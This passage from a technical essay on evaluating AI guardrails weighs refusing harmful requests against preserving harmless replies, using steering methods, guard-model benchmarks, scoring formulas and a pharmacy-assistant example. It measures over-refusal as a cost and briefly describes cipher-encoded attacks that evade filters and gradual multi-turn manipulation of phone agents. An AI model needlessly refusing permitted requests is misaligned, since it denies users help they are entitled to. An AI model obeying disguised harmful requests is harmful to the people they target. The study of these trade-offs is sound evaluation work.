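The models already refuse some harmful prompts without steering, since a reworded version of a successful attack often fails. Every method raised correction and lowered preservation on every model, but the size of the drop in preservation varied widely. On Gemma, unconditional steering and AdaSteer reached almost the same correction, 87.1 and 87.6, but unconditional steering left 28.4% of the harmless prompts unrefused, compared with 86.7% for AdaSteer.

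Applying the distance formula to these scores helps to separate better methods from stricter ones.

| | No steering | Unconditional | CAST | AlphaSteer | AdaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

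On the four smaller models, unconditional steering mostly left the distance about the same or reduced it. The models refused more harmful and harmless prompts alike but got no better at telling them apart, as one would expect from lowering the threshold for refusal. AlphaSteer and AdaSteer increased the distance on all five models, so part of their improvement comes from better distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

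CAST is more disappointing, because its distance on the smaller models is no greater than the unsteered model's, even though its switch is supposed to recognise harmful prompts. In this experiment, CAST used the same refusal vector and strength as unconditional steering, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of how often the switch was on. On Gemma, CAST produced 58% as many extra refusals as unconditional steering on harmful prompts, and 31% as many on harmless ones. So the switch was probably on for nearly a third of the harmless prompts, which is far worse than the 2.4% refusal rate that Lee and colleagues found with Hermes 2 Pro on general instructions.

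The likely reason is that Canesse and colleagues trained the switch on harmful prompts and the original method's harmless ones, which were general instructions. It therefore had little chance to learn to tell a harmful question from a harmless one in the same words. AlphaSteer has a similar weakness. Its push is close to zero only for prompts whose states resemble those of the harmless prompts used to build its matrix, which were also largely general instructions. Adding near neutrals to the harmless prompts might improve both methods, as it did for Chen's filter.

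The ranking of methods also depends on the model. On Llama 4 Scout, which is much larger than the others, unconditional steering preserved 94.5% of harmless prompts and had the greatest distance of all. AlphaSteer had the highest correction on this model but the lowest preservation. The researchers chose the strength for each method and model on separate validation prompts, which apparently led to a gentler setting for unconditional steering on Scout and a stronger one for AlphaSteer. They measured only one setting per method, so the results don't show how a gentler AlphaSteer would have performed.

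Small differences in the table deserve little weight. When GPT-4o wrote the surrounding prompts instead of Mistral Large, with the same instructions and guardrail, CAST's preservation fell from 70.8% to 60.6% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 76.8% to 66.4% on Gemma. These drops of about ten points are larger than several of the gaps between methods, although the order of the methods stayed the same when averaged over the four smaller models.

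Canesse and colleagues also gave each steered model the MMLU exam, since many papers use general exams as evidence that a safety measure does no harm. On Llama 3.1 8B, CAST lowered the exam score by 0.07 points and preservation by 26.3 points. On Gemma, it lowered them by 0.52 and 22.0 points. The exam questions are too different from the harmful prompts for CAST's switch to turn on by mistake often.

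The opposite also happened, though the paper discusses it less. On Mistral 7B, AdaSteer answered 96.0% of the harmless neighbours but lost 11.85 points on the exam. AlphaSteer answered 95.8% and lost 10.29 points. Since the preservation score counts only refusals, the steered models may well have given worse answers to the harmless neighbours too. In the stricter sense of preservation, both methods harmed Mistral more than the main results suggest.

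### Overblocking by words and by structure

The two kinds of harmless neighbour show what a guardrail is reacting to. *Lexical overblocking* is refusing harmless prompts because they contain words from the harmful one. *Structural overblocking* is refusing them because they have the same form, although the harmful subject is gone. At the pharmacy, refusing to tell a customer whether warfarin is the same stuff as rat poison would be lexical overblocking, and refusing to answer "Can I use this sunscreen with my usual moisturiser?" would be structural.

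The same method can fail in different ways on different models. CAST's losses were mainly structural on Llama 3.1 8B and mainly lexical on Gemma. AlphaSteer on Llama had a low lexical loss but a high structural one, so counting refusals of harmless prompts with alarming words, as many tests do, would have missed most of the loss. AdaSteer refused many prompts on Llama because of their words. Unconditional steering had large losses of both kinds on Llama and Gemma.

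The multiple-choice format may confound the structural results. Some of the original harmful prompts are multiple-choice questions. Their structural neighbours keep the list of choices, while the prompts that share harmful words do not. A guardrail triggered by the multiple-choice format alone would therefore appear to have a structural problem. This is unlikely to explain the results on Llama, because MMLU is entirely multiple-choice and neither CAST nor AlphaSteer lost more than 2.5 points on it.

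The two problems need different repairs. The pharmacy could reduce lexical overblocking by adding harmless questions about warfarin to the examples that define "neutral". That would do little for the sunscreen customer, whose problem calls for examples of the form "can I use X with Y" where X and Y aren't medicines. The bell curve for each type of neutral question has its own centre.

### Filters and instructions

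Commercial and open filters show the same spread. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models, which are classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe. The ShieldGemma models and LlamaGuard 2 blocked safe text far more often than they let unsafe text through. For WildGuard, LlamaGuard 4 and several others, letting unsafe text through was the more common error. If all 18 models lay on the same trade-off curve, these differences would only reflect different choices of threshold.

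Some models do well on both numbers, so raising one doesn't have to lower the other. On users' prompts, PolyGuard-8B missed 9.58% of the unsafe ones and flagged 9.11% of the safe ones, which gives a distance of 2.6. The task also matters, because guard models were less accurate on the reasoning that some models write out before they answer than on prompts. YuFeng-XGuard-8B was the most balanced on this reasoning. It missed 13.65% of the unsafe reasoning and flagged 15.77% of the safe reasoning, which gives a distance of 2.1, almost the same as the filter in the opening example.

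These figures probably overstate how well the filters work. Wu and colleagues took their safe prompts from logs of real conversations and their unsafe ones from a benchmark of attacks, so the two groups differ in style as well as in safety. Attacks can also collapse the distance between the two groups' scores. When attackers encoded their requests, for example with a simple letter-substitution cipher, PolyGuard-8B's F1 score on reasoning was 15.25%, compared with 82.57% overall. If a filter can't read a message, the score it gives contains little information about that message, and moving the threshold won't help much.

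*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a smaller comparison by Artificial Analysis, also reports that some guard models catch more unsafe prompts but block more harmless ones, while others do the reverse. The company partnered with NVIDIA, which makes several of the models compared, but describes its analysis as independent.

A strong correlation between safety and needless refusals across many models, measured with prompts from a benchmark such as *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), would show that models which refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. This would not establish what happens when a developer makes one model stricter, because separately built models differ both in how well they tell the two kinds of request apart and in how cautious their developers wanted them to be. The correlation mixes the effects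 of these two differences.

Comparing the same model with and without a guardrail avoids this problem. An, Cai and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Alignment Is Local*, using agents that operate a phone by looking at its screen. They added a short instruction to the system prompt telling the agent to refuse requests that violate privacy, skip confirmations or are otherwise risky. They measured how often the agent's responses to 172 single requests materially advanced a harmful aim.

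| Model | Harmful responses: without → with the instruction | Needless refusals with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 76.7% → 37.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.7% → 23.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.1% → 14.5% | 2.2% |

Here the guardrail seems to do almost no harm to neutral replies. But there were only 23 harmless scenarios, and an agent that needlessly refused 10% of the time would still get through all 23 without refusing about one time in eleven. An and colleagues also counted only refusals, and they judged the agents' responses, not what the agents then did on a phone.

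The guardrail may also have done little harm to neutral replies because it worked better on the easier cases, where the user stated the harmful aim openly, than on those where the user disguised it as a routine task. For Claude, harmful responses fell by 13.9 points for open requests and 5.8 points for disguised ones. The harmless scenarios had no harmful aim to state, so they would rarely trigger a guardrail that responds mainly to explicit statements.

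Users also succeeded more often with harmful aims when they approached them gradually. In four-turn conversations, all three models still advanced those aims in 34.9% to 58.1% of cases with the guardrail in place. An and colleagues report needless refusals only for single requests. A stricter instruction might prevent some of these failures, but the study doesn't show how many replies to ordinary requests it would spoil.

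### How much of the trade-off is a law

If some neutral conversations look more like triggers than some triggering ones do, a guardrail that gains adherence only by becoming more sensitive will lose some preservation. This explains part of the trade-off for thresholds and steering strengths, and presumably also for instructions in a prompt.

The amount of overlap between the groups is not fixed in the same way. On Qwen 2.5 3B, unconditional steering raised correction by 56 points and lowered preservation by 32, while AlphaSteer raised correction by 52 and lowered preservation by 4. The size of the trade-off therefore depends mainly on the method, the model and the neutral conversations in the test.

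Some overlap will probably remain with any method, because it may be unclear from the conversation whether the condition holds. If careful labellers disagree about "I take warfarin. What can I have for a headache?", there is no correct score for a filter to learn.

The pharmacy can also compare the two guardrails' distances to check whether they are on the same curve. The strict guardrail, with 96% adherence and 90% preservation, has a distance of 1.75 + 1.28 = 3.0. The selective one, with 85% and 99%, has a distance of 1.04 + 2.33 = 3.4. If the model holds, the selective guardrail is better at recognising the condition but is set to fire less often. If it were set to fire more often, so that preservation fell to 90%, the model predicts about 98% adherence, compared with 96% for the strict guardrail.

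But this conclusion depends on very few replies. After correction for noise, the selective guardrail changed 4 of the 400 neutral replies. If it had changed 12, its distance would be 2.9, and the strict guardrail would be slightly better.

The pharmacy can find out by measuring each guardrail at several settings. With a filter, this takes little extra work, because the pharmacy can score all 600 conversations once and then apply any threshold to the stored scores. With steering, it has to generate the replies again at each strength. A guardrail written into the system prompt has no numeric setting to adjust, so the pharmacy would have to write a few versions, from mild to stern, and test each one on both halves of the set.

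## How should the two numbers be combined into one judgement?

A guardrail *dominates* its rival if it scores higher on both adherence and preservation, or higher on one and equal on the other. Choosing between the two then requires no formula. Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice*, report such a case. Their program writes its own guardrails by trying out rules on 100 labelled conversations, then tightening, loosening, merging or deleting them based on their mistakes. On 652 new conversations, half of them harmful, the finished rules caught 93% of the harmful ones. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from NVIDIA, also caught 93%, but 18% of what it flagged was harmless, compared with 10% for Lattice. Because half the conversations were harmless, this means NeMo flagged about 20% of the harmless ones and Lattice about 10%.

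An option that dominates on two numbers can lose that dominance when a third is added. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) corrected about 20,000 facts in a model, one after another. On Llama 3, their method scored 98.0 for making the corrections stick and 60.4 for leaving other facts alone, while none of the seven rival methods scored above 68.7 on the first measure or 50.1 on the second. Their method also led on both measures on Qwen 2.5, but ordinary fine-tuning was better on that model at carrying the corrections over to rephrased questions (69.3 against 55.1). The pharmacy could find something similar if it splits preservation by distance from the trigger, because a guardrail that does better overall may do worse on the minimal pairs.

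A guardrail that changes even one neutral reply can't dominate the baseline, which preserves them all by definition. The uncorrected Llama 3 scored only 7.2 for the corrections but 89.8 for the other facts, where the best method scored 60.4. So we can use dominance to help choose between guardrails, but rarely to decide whether to have one at all.

The pharmacy can't choose a guardrail from the two numbers alone, because each guardrail is better on one of them. The strict guardrail has 96% adherence and 90% preservation, and the selective one has 85% and 99%. The pharmacy has to decide how much of one it would give up for more of the other, and a ready-made formula already has that trade-off built in.

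### Scores that merge the two numbers

Three simple scores use only adherence (a) and preservation (s), written as fractions.

| Score | Formula | Strict | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | 2as / (a + s) | 0.929 | 0.915 |
| Youden's J | a + s − 1 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Minimum | the smaller of a and s | 0.90 | 0.85 |

All three put the strict guardrail first, but for different reasons. Youden's J, which comes from medical testing, always gives equal weight to a point of adherence and a point of preservation. The strict guardrail is 11 points ahead on adherence and 9 behind on preservation, so it leads by 2.

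The harmonic mean gives more weight to whichever number is lower. At adherence a and preservation s, one more point of adherence raises the score as much as (s/a)² points of preservation. That is 1.36 points for the selective guardrail, whose adherence is the lower number, and 0.88 for the strict one. The advantage of this score is that it stays low when either number is very low. A guardrail that always fires, with 100% adherence and no preservation, has an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of zero.

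*BalancEdit* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the harmonic mean for a similar trade-off in models that answer questions about images. In its example, an editor wants the model to call HP computers Lenovo. One method made the model say "Lenovo" for other brands too, and even for a black picture. Another changed the answer for the original picture but not for a related picture of an HP computer. The harmonic mean is low for both kinds of failure. However, *BalancEdit* averages three numbers, of which two measure how well a correction spreads (to rephrased questions and to related images) and only one measures whether other answers stay the same. The pharmacy would likewise give adherence more weight than preservation, perhaps without noticing, if it averaged adherence in English, adherence in Polish and preservation.

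If the score is the minimum of the two numbers, a high number can't make up for a low one, but the higher number has no effect on the score. The selective guardrail's preservation could fall from 99% to 85%, changing 60 neutral replies instead of 4, and its score would still be 0.85.

Published comparisons often use a fourth score, F1, which is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Recall is the share of triggering conversations in which the guardrail fires, and precision is the share of its firings that were correct. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, used F1 alongside recall and the false-positive rate to compare 19 guardrail models on content from fields such as finance, law and social media. They chose F1 because it reflects both safety and permissiveness, but it can't show whether a model tends to miss unsafe content or to flag safe content. On messaging platforms,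 LLM Guard and WildGuard had nearly equal F1 scores (76.8 and 76.0), but LLM Guard caught 78.1% of the unsafe examples and WildGuard 85.1%, so WildGuard presumably also flagged more of the safe ones.

A bigger problem with F1 is that it depends on the mix of the test set. If the set has r neutral conversations for every triggering one, and the guardrail fires in a share f of the neutral ones, then

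F1 = 2a / (1 + a + r·f)

The tester chooses r. The following figures for the pharmacy treat every changed neutral reply as a firing.

| Test set | Strict | Selective |
|---|---|---|
| 200 triggering, 200 neutral | 0.932 | 0.914 |
| 200 triggering, 400 neutral | 0.889 | 0.909 |
| 200 triggering, 19,800 neutral | 0.162 | 0.599 |

The guardrails and their adherence and preservation are the same in every row. But the strict guardrail wins on the first test set and loses on the second, only because the pharmacy added 200 neutral conversations. The other three scores don't have this problem, because adherence and preservation each have their own denominator.

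Broadhurst and colleagues' results show how much F1 can depend on the share of harmful conversations. On their half-harmful test set, F1 was 91% for Lattice, 87% for NeMo, 66% for Llama Guard and 48% for a list of keywords. Llama Guard caught only half of the harmful conversations, but 98% of its flags were correct, so it flagged only about 1% of the harmless ones. If all four systems kept the same error rates and 1% of conversations were harmful, the two best systems would become the two worst, with F1 at roughly 40% for Llama Guard, 21% for the keywords, 15% for Lattice and 8% for NeMo. The mix also affects how Lattice builds its rules, because it keeps an edit only if F1 doesn't fall. On a balanced set, it will accept many false alarms that would be intolerable if harmful conversations were rare.

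### Putting a value on each conversation

The pharmacy can state its own exchange rate between the two numbers instead of relying on a hidden one. Let p be the prevalence, the share of real conversations that are triggering, which the pharmacy can estimate from its logs. Let b be the benefit of a correct referral that the baseline would not have given, and c the harm of a changed neutral reply. Both b and c can be measured in any unit, as long as it is the same for both.

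A conversation is triggering with probability p. The guardrail then improves the outcome with probability a − a₀, where a₀ is the adherence of the baseline. With probability 1 − p the conversation is neutral, and the guardrail changes the reply with probability 1 − s. The average value per conversation, compared with having no guardrail, is therefore

V = p(a − a₀)b − (1 − p)(1 − s)c

Suppose 1% of the pharmacy's conversations are triggering. Out of 10,000 conversations, 100 are about combining medicines and 9,900 are not.

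| | Correct referrals added | Neutral replies changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strict guardrail | 76 | 990 |
| Selective guardrail | 65 | 99 |

The strict guardrail is better than none only if 76 referrals are worth more than 990 ordinary answers, so b has to be more than 13 times c. The selective guardrail is better than none if b is more than 1.5 times c. Choosing the strict guardrail over the selective one adds 11 referrals but changes another 891 ordinary answers, so it is worthwhile only if b is more than 81 times c.

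These break-even ratios fall quickly as triggering conversations become more common.

| Prevalence | Selective beats none if b/c exceeds | Strict beats none if b/c exceeds | Strict beats selective if b/c exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 | 13 | 81 |
| 5% | 0.3 | 2.5 | 16 |
| 20% | 0.06 | 0.5 | 3.3 |

If the pharmacy values one prevented ruling as much as 20 ordinary answers, it should use the selective guardrail at a prevalence of 1% and the strict one at 5% or 20%. So the better guardrail depends on what customers ask and how much the mistakes matter, which tests of the guardrails can't show.

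Youden's J ranks guardrails in the same order as V when pb = (1 − p)c, which means that all the triggering conversations together matter as much as all the neutral ones together. This makes b four times c at a prevalence of 20%, which may be reasonable, but 99 times c at 1%. Someone who picks the strict guardrail for its higher J accepts that ratio, probably without knowing it.

The formula can also help to set a guardrail's threshold, if it is adjustable. The pharmacy should keep lowering the threshold as long as each point of preservation lost adds more than (1 − p)c / (pb) points of adherence. If b is 20 times c, the required gain is about 5 points at a prevalence of 1% and 0.2 points at 20%, so the same filter should be far more sensitive at the higher prevalence.

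### The medical version of the same calculation

Medical researchers have a well-developed form of this calculation, called decision-curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. It helps to judge whether a test or prediction model is good enough to decide which patients to treat. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the formula:

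net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

Adherence corresponds to the test's sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, and preservation corresponds to its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. The weight w is the harm of treating a healthy patient divided by the benefit of treating an ill one (c/b). Dividing V by b gives the same formula except for a₀. That term is needed because the pharmacy's assistant already refers 20% of the relevant customers without a guardrail, whereas doctors who treat nobody find no cancers.

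Doctors can set w indirectly. Vickers and colleagues imagine one who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor accepts 9 unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, so w is 1/9, and offers a biopsy to any patient whose risk is above 10%. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the general rule, which is to treat a patient if the expected profit exceeds the expected loss. If treating an ill patient brings a profit P and treating a healthy one brings a loss L, the lowest risk that justifies treatment is L / (L + P), which is 10% when P is 9 times L.

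In Vickers and colleagues' invented example, 10% of the men have the dangerous cancer, and a test flags 40% of these men and 10% of the others. At the 10% threshold, the test's net benefit is 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.03, which is as good as finding 3 cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. Biopsying every man has a net benefit at the same threshold of 0.1 − 0.9 × 1/9 = 0, the same as biopsying none.

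The pharmacy could also ask its pharmacists how many ordinary answers they would let a guardrail spoil to prevent one ruling on a combination. They will probably disagree, as doctors and patients do. Decision-curve analysis accounts for such disagreement by calculating the net benefit for a range of reasonable preferences. Vickers and colleagues recommend a test if it has the highest net benefit throughout that range. For prostate biopsy, they end the range at a threshold of 20% because they think it would be unreasonable to demand a higher risk before doing one.

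Suppose the pharmacists' answers range from 5 to 50. At a prevalence of 1%, the selective guardrail is best for all of them, and at 20% the strict one is. In both cases they don't need to agree, and the pharmacy's time is better spent finding out the prevalence. At 5%, the break-even ratio of 16 falls within their range, so they do need to resolve their disagreement.

Decision curves always include the option of treating everyone, which for the pharmacy means sending every customer to a pharmacist. At a prevalence of 1%, sending everyone beats the strict guardrail only if preventing one ruling is worth about 2,200 ordinary answers. At 20%, the figure is 90, which is high but perhaps not absurd if the rulings could lead to deaths. Vickers and colleagues also subtract a fixed amount from a test's net benefit to account for the harm or trouble of the test itself. A filter that delays every reply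 by a second should lose some net benefit in the same way, since all 10,000 customers have to wait.

The main objection to this method is that b and c may be unknowable. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on breast irradiation, traces net benefit to an older formula by Peirce that assigns a "profit" to each correct detection and a "loss" to each false alarm. It adds that in most applications nobody can measure either one. Using a range of ratios reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to choose the ends of the range.

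### What a spoiled answer costs

User studies can at least show which kinds of spoiled answer people mind most. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, 480 people in the United States rated 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. For each pair, they imagined having a harmless or malicious motive, such as collecting classic jokes for a coffee-table book or finding jokes to offend people. The reply was a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a refusal that pointed to something related, partial compliance, or a full answer. Participants rated it on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, satisfaction and frustration.

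Partial compliance lowered positive ratings, relative to a full answer, by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Refusals that gave a reason or an alternative fell in between. The ratings depended most on whether the reply matched what participants expected, and hardly at all on their imagined motives.

This suggests that c depends heavily on what a guardrail does when it fires by mistake. If 5% of the pharmacy's conversations are triggering and b is 10 times c, the selective guardrail is better. If a friendlier referral made a spoiled answer half as harmful, b would be 20 times c and the strict guardrail would be better, even though both guardrails' adherence and preservation stayed the same.

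But a user's rating of a reply doesn't measure the harm the reply does. The partially compliant replies in this study were deliberately vague and gave no notice that information was being withheld. A customer with a swollen ankle might like a vague answer about ibuprofen and still not learn that it could help her. Ratings are even less useful for estimating b, because participants liked full answers best even when they were playing malicious users, and a pharmacy customer who hoped to hear "yes" may well resent a correct referral. Participants were also playing a role and judging single, prewritten replies, so their frustration may be milder than that of someone who needs an answer.

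c also gives the same weight to changes that have little in common. About 6 of the strict guardrail's 40 changed replies were improvements. If the pharmacy counts these as gains, the net loss falls from 40 replies to 28, and at a prevalence of 1% the strict guardrail is better than none when b exceeds 9 times c, rather than 13 times c. The pharmacy could also weight needless referrals, lost details and added warnings separately, but it would then have more weights to justify.

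### When nobody will name a price

An organisation that can't or won't say how many spoiled answers a prevented injury is worth can set a floor for one number and maximise the other. This is easy to explain and audit, and it suits cases where a law or contract requires a minimum. A floor can also reflect a judgement that some failures are unacceptable however many good answers the guardrail preserves. V can't reflect that judgement, because enough good answers can always make up for a bad one.

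The choice of floor can decide the result. Only the selective guardrail qualifies if the pharmacy requires at least 95% preservation, and only the strict one qualifies if it requires at least 90% adherence. If it requires at least 90% preservation, both qualify and the strict one wins on adherence, but it preserved exactly 360 of 400 replies, so changing one more would have disqualified it. Exceeding the floor also earns no credit. With a preservation floor of 95%, a guardrail with 96.1% adherence and 95% preservation would beat one with 96% adherence and 99.9% preservation.

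A floor on preservation still implies a trade-off between spoiled ordinary answers and prevented rulings. At a prevalence of 1%, a minimum of 95% preservation allows 495 changed replies in 10,000 conversations. Since the baseline already handles 20 of the 100 triggering conversations correctly, even a guardrail with perfect adherence adds only 80 correct referrals. If it only just meets the floor, it spoils about six ordinary answers for each ruling it prevents. The pharmacy should calculate this ratio before it chooses a floor.

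A related method is to compare guardrails at the same false-alarm rate. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, used it on 15 open models to test whether monitors that look for harmful requests in a model's internal state catch more of them than the model itself refuses. For each model, the researchers set the monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused, typically about 4.5% of them. Without this matching, the comparison would have been unfair, because any monitor catches more harmful requests if it flags more prompts.

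The prompts were existing requests that had new wording, such as harmful ones with a respectable justification and harmless ones with alarming words. The models typically refused 32% of the harmful prompts. At the same false-alarm rate, a monitor called Latent Guard caught 23% when it read the model's state at the end of the user's message, and 44% when it read the state just before the reply. (The median gain within a model was only about 7 points, because the two medians of 32% and 44% don't come from the same model.)

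However, matching doesn't correct errors in the labels. A script marked a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a list. A check of 135 replies to harmful prompts, all of which the script had counted as answers, found that only 13 gave harmful help. Many of the others were partial answers or refusals that used none of the listed phrases. The monitor therefore got credit for catching some requests that the model had already handled safely.

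The result can also depend on which harmless prompts are used to match the rate. Mishra and colleagues used both ordinary instructions containing a violent-sounding word or two and harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. When they matched the rate on the violent-sounding instructions alone, some monitors with more training caught about 50 percentage points more harmful prompts than the models refused. But at that threshold, one of these monitors flagged 59% of the jailbreak-style harmless prompts, while the models refused 4%. When they matched on the jailbreak-style prompts instead, the same monitors did worse than the models' refusals. The pharmacy could make a similar mistake if it matched two guardrails on questions about opening hours and then deployed the one that fails on questions about warfarin and milk.

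When the neutral conversations are well chosen, matching shows which guardrail is better at recognising its condition, but not which one to deploy at its current setting. The strict guardrail came first on all three simple scores. But if the selective one reached about 98% adherence at 90% preservation, as the bell-curve model predicts, it would dominate at that setting, and there would be little reason to keep the strict one.

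Matching requires a threshold that the tester can adjust, and many guardrails don't have one. Kang and colleagues could not use measures based on confidence scores because several commercial filters, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, return only a verdict. For such filters, the tester has to compare the available settings and use V or a floor instead.

### Several guardrails in one prompt

All these methods judge a guardrail as a whole, but a prompt often contains several, and some may be useless or harmful. *Do Your Guardrails Even Guard?* (Das Antar, Huan and Banovic, 2025) presents a method for estimating what each one contributes. In one experiment, GPT-4o judged whether résumés were of high or low quality, with up to seven guardrails in its prompt. Some described what experts look for, some told the model to ignore the applicant's name, gender or ethnicity, and one made the deliberately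 false claim that good applicants have less experience and more employment gaps.

The method looks for the probability with which each guardrail should be switched on:

1. Choose a probability for each guardrail.
2. For each résumé, toss a weighted coin for each guardrail to decide whether it goes into the prompt, and collect the model's verdicts.
3. Compare the distribution of these verdicts with that of the experts' verdicts, using KL divergence. The smaller the divergence, the more plausible the probabilities.
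4. Change the probabilities slightly and repeat, keeping changes that reduce the divergence more often than changes that increase it.

After thousands of rounds, each guardrail has a range of plausible probabilities. An average well above 0.5 means the guardrail helps, one well below 0.5 means it does harm, and one near 0.5 means it makes little difference. Running GPT-4o on all 4,870 résumés with all 128 combinations of seven guardrails would have taken 623,360 queries, so the researchers collected 102,400 verdicts and trained a small neural network on them to predict the rest.

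The method rejected the wrong guardrail, which averaged 0.35. It also showed that guardrails that are useful together can become redundant when another is added. Two guardrails that listed experts' criteria averaged 0.54 and 0.58 when used together. Adding a third with overlapping but more specific criteria lowered their averages to 0.38 and 0.36, while the third averaged 0.64. Das Antar and colleagues conclude that guardrails that work well alone may cancel each other's effects.

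The model's verdicts improved modestly. F1 rose from 0.65 without guardrails to 0.71 for the résumés, and from 0.62 to 0.66 in a second experiment on predicting whether defendants would reoffend. Those scores come from randomly choosing whether to apply each guardrail in each case, which would be hard to justify to a job applicant. Keeping only the guardrails whose average was above 0.5 gave F1 scores of 0.68 and 0.63, the same as the best fixed combination.

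The third step also has a weakness, because it compares only overall proportions. Half the résumés in the data were of high quality, so a model that approved only the other half would match the experts' distribution perfectly. A guardrail may also have a purpose that the data don't measure. In the reoffending experiment, the method rejected the instructions to ignore names, gender and ethnicity because they moved the verdicts away from the recorded outcomes, but a court might still want to keep those instructions.

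If the pharmacy has three guardrails, on combinations, doses and diagnoses, it can take the simpler approach of testing all eight ways to switch them on and off. This takes 4,800 replies for its 600 conversations, and the pharmacy can check each reply against the right answer for that conversation. The contribution of the guardrail on combinations is then V with all three switched on minus V with only the other two. If the guardrail on doses already sends most of these customers to a pharmacist, the one on combinations will add little adherence, however well it scored alone, and it may still spoil some ordinary answers.

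## What happens to the two numbers on real traffic?

A third of the conversations in the pharmacy's test set are triggering, but among real customers the share may be closer to 1%. At 1%, if the guardrails perform as they did in the test, the strict one would fire correctly 96 times in 10,000 conversations and change 990 neutral replies. If every changed reply is a needless referral, only 9% of its 1,086 firings would be correct. The selective guardrail would fire correctly 85 times and needlessly 99 times, so 46% of its firings would be correct.

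With prevalence p, adherence a and a rate of false firing f, the formula is

correct share of firings = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·f)

| Prevalence | Strict guardrail | Selective guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (the test set) | 83% | 98% |
| 5% | 34% | 82% |
| 1% | 9% | 46% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 8% |

This is the worst case. If only half of the changed replies were needless referrals, the shares at 1% prevalence would be 16% and 63%.

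A guardrail whose firings are mostly wrong can still be worth having, because the value formula already counts every spoiled answer. The share of wrong firings matters most to people who have to act on each one. If each referral also alerted a pharmacist, about ten of every eleven alerts from the strict guardrail would be unnecessary, and the pharmacist might soon stop reading them.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a test that found every case and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of healthy people would flag about ten healthy people for each sick one.

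*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect in real conversations with Ash, a mental-health support chatbot. A language model checked each conversation for signs of suicide risk or self-harm, and clinicians labelled a random sample of 600 without seeing its results. The model flagged all 6 cases that the clinicians found. It wrongly flagged only 5 of the other 594 (0.8%), but those 5 made up almost half of its 11 flags.

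### Estimating prevalence without labelling everything

The clinicians' labels also give an estimated prevalence of 1.0% (6 in 600). Random sampling is simplest, but nearly all the conversations it selects for labelling are neutral. The pharmacy can reduce the labelling work by sampling likely triggers more heavily. Suppose a search for medicine names flags 300 of last month's 10,000 conversations, and staff label half of the flagged ones and one in twenty of the rest.

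| | Conversations | Labelled | Found triggering | Each one stands for | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 150 | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 9,700 | 485 | 1 | 20 | 20 |

The estimate is 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Without the reweighting, it would be 41 of the 635 labelled conversations, or 6.5%. The pharmacy also has to check the unflagged group, because messages like "warfrin + nurofen ok??" end up there. The method's weakness is that each conversation found in that group counts as 20, so finding none instead of one would have given 0.8%, and finding two would have given 1.2%.

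Simply counting the judge's flags is less accurate. Stamatis and colleagues' judge flagged 1.8% of the random sample, nearly twice the share that the clinicians found. A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

prevalence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of real cases flagged − false-alarm rate)

At the same setting, the judge flagged 2.4% of the 20,000 conversations the sample came from. That gives (0.024 − 0.008) / (1 − 0.008) = 1.6%. The gap between 1.0% and 1.6% is unsurprising because the sample contained only six cases.

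Prevalence also depends on whether users or messages are counted. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The Decoder converts the first figure to about 1.2 million people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users. The share of messages is the relevant figure for a guardrail that checks each message. OpenAI cautions that with events this rare, small differences in measurement can change the estimates considerably.

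### How small losses add up

Suppose a filter fires wrongly on 1% of neutral messages. If the errors are independent, a customer who sends 20 neutral messages has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of getting at least one needless referral. In practice, someone who keeps mentioning warfarin probably sets off the filter several times, while most customers never do. If all the false firings fell on the same 1% of customers, only 1% would get a needless referral, rather than 18%.

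Losses from several guardrails accumulate in a similar way. The real prompts that Mu and colleagues collected contain about five guardrails on average. If each preserves 98% of neutral replies, and whether one spoils a reply is unrelated to whether the others do, together they preserve 0.98⁵ ≈ 90%. Independence is close to the worst case here, because the total would be 98% if all five spoiled the same replies and 90% if no two spoiled the same one. The total could be lower if guardrails interact, since five instructions in one prompt may spoil a reply that none of them would spoil alone.

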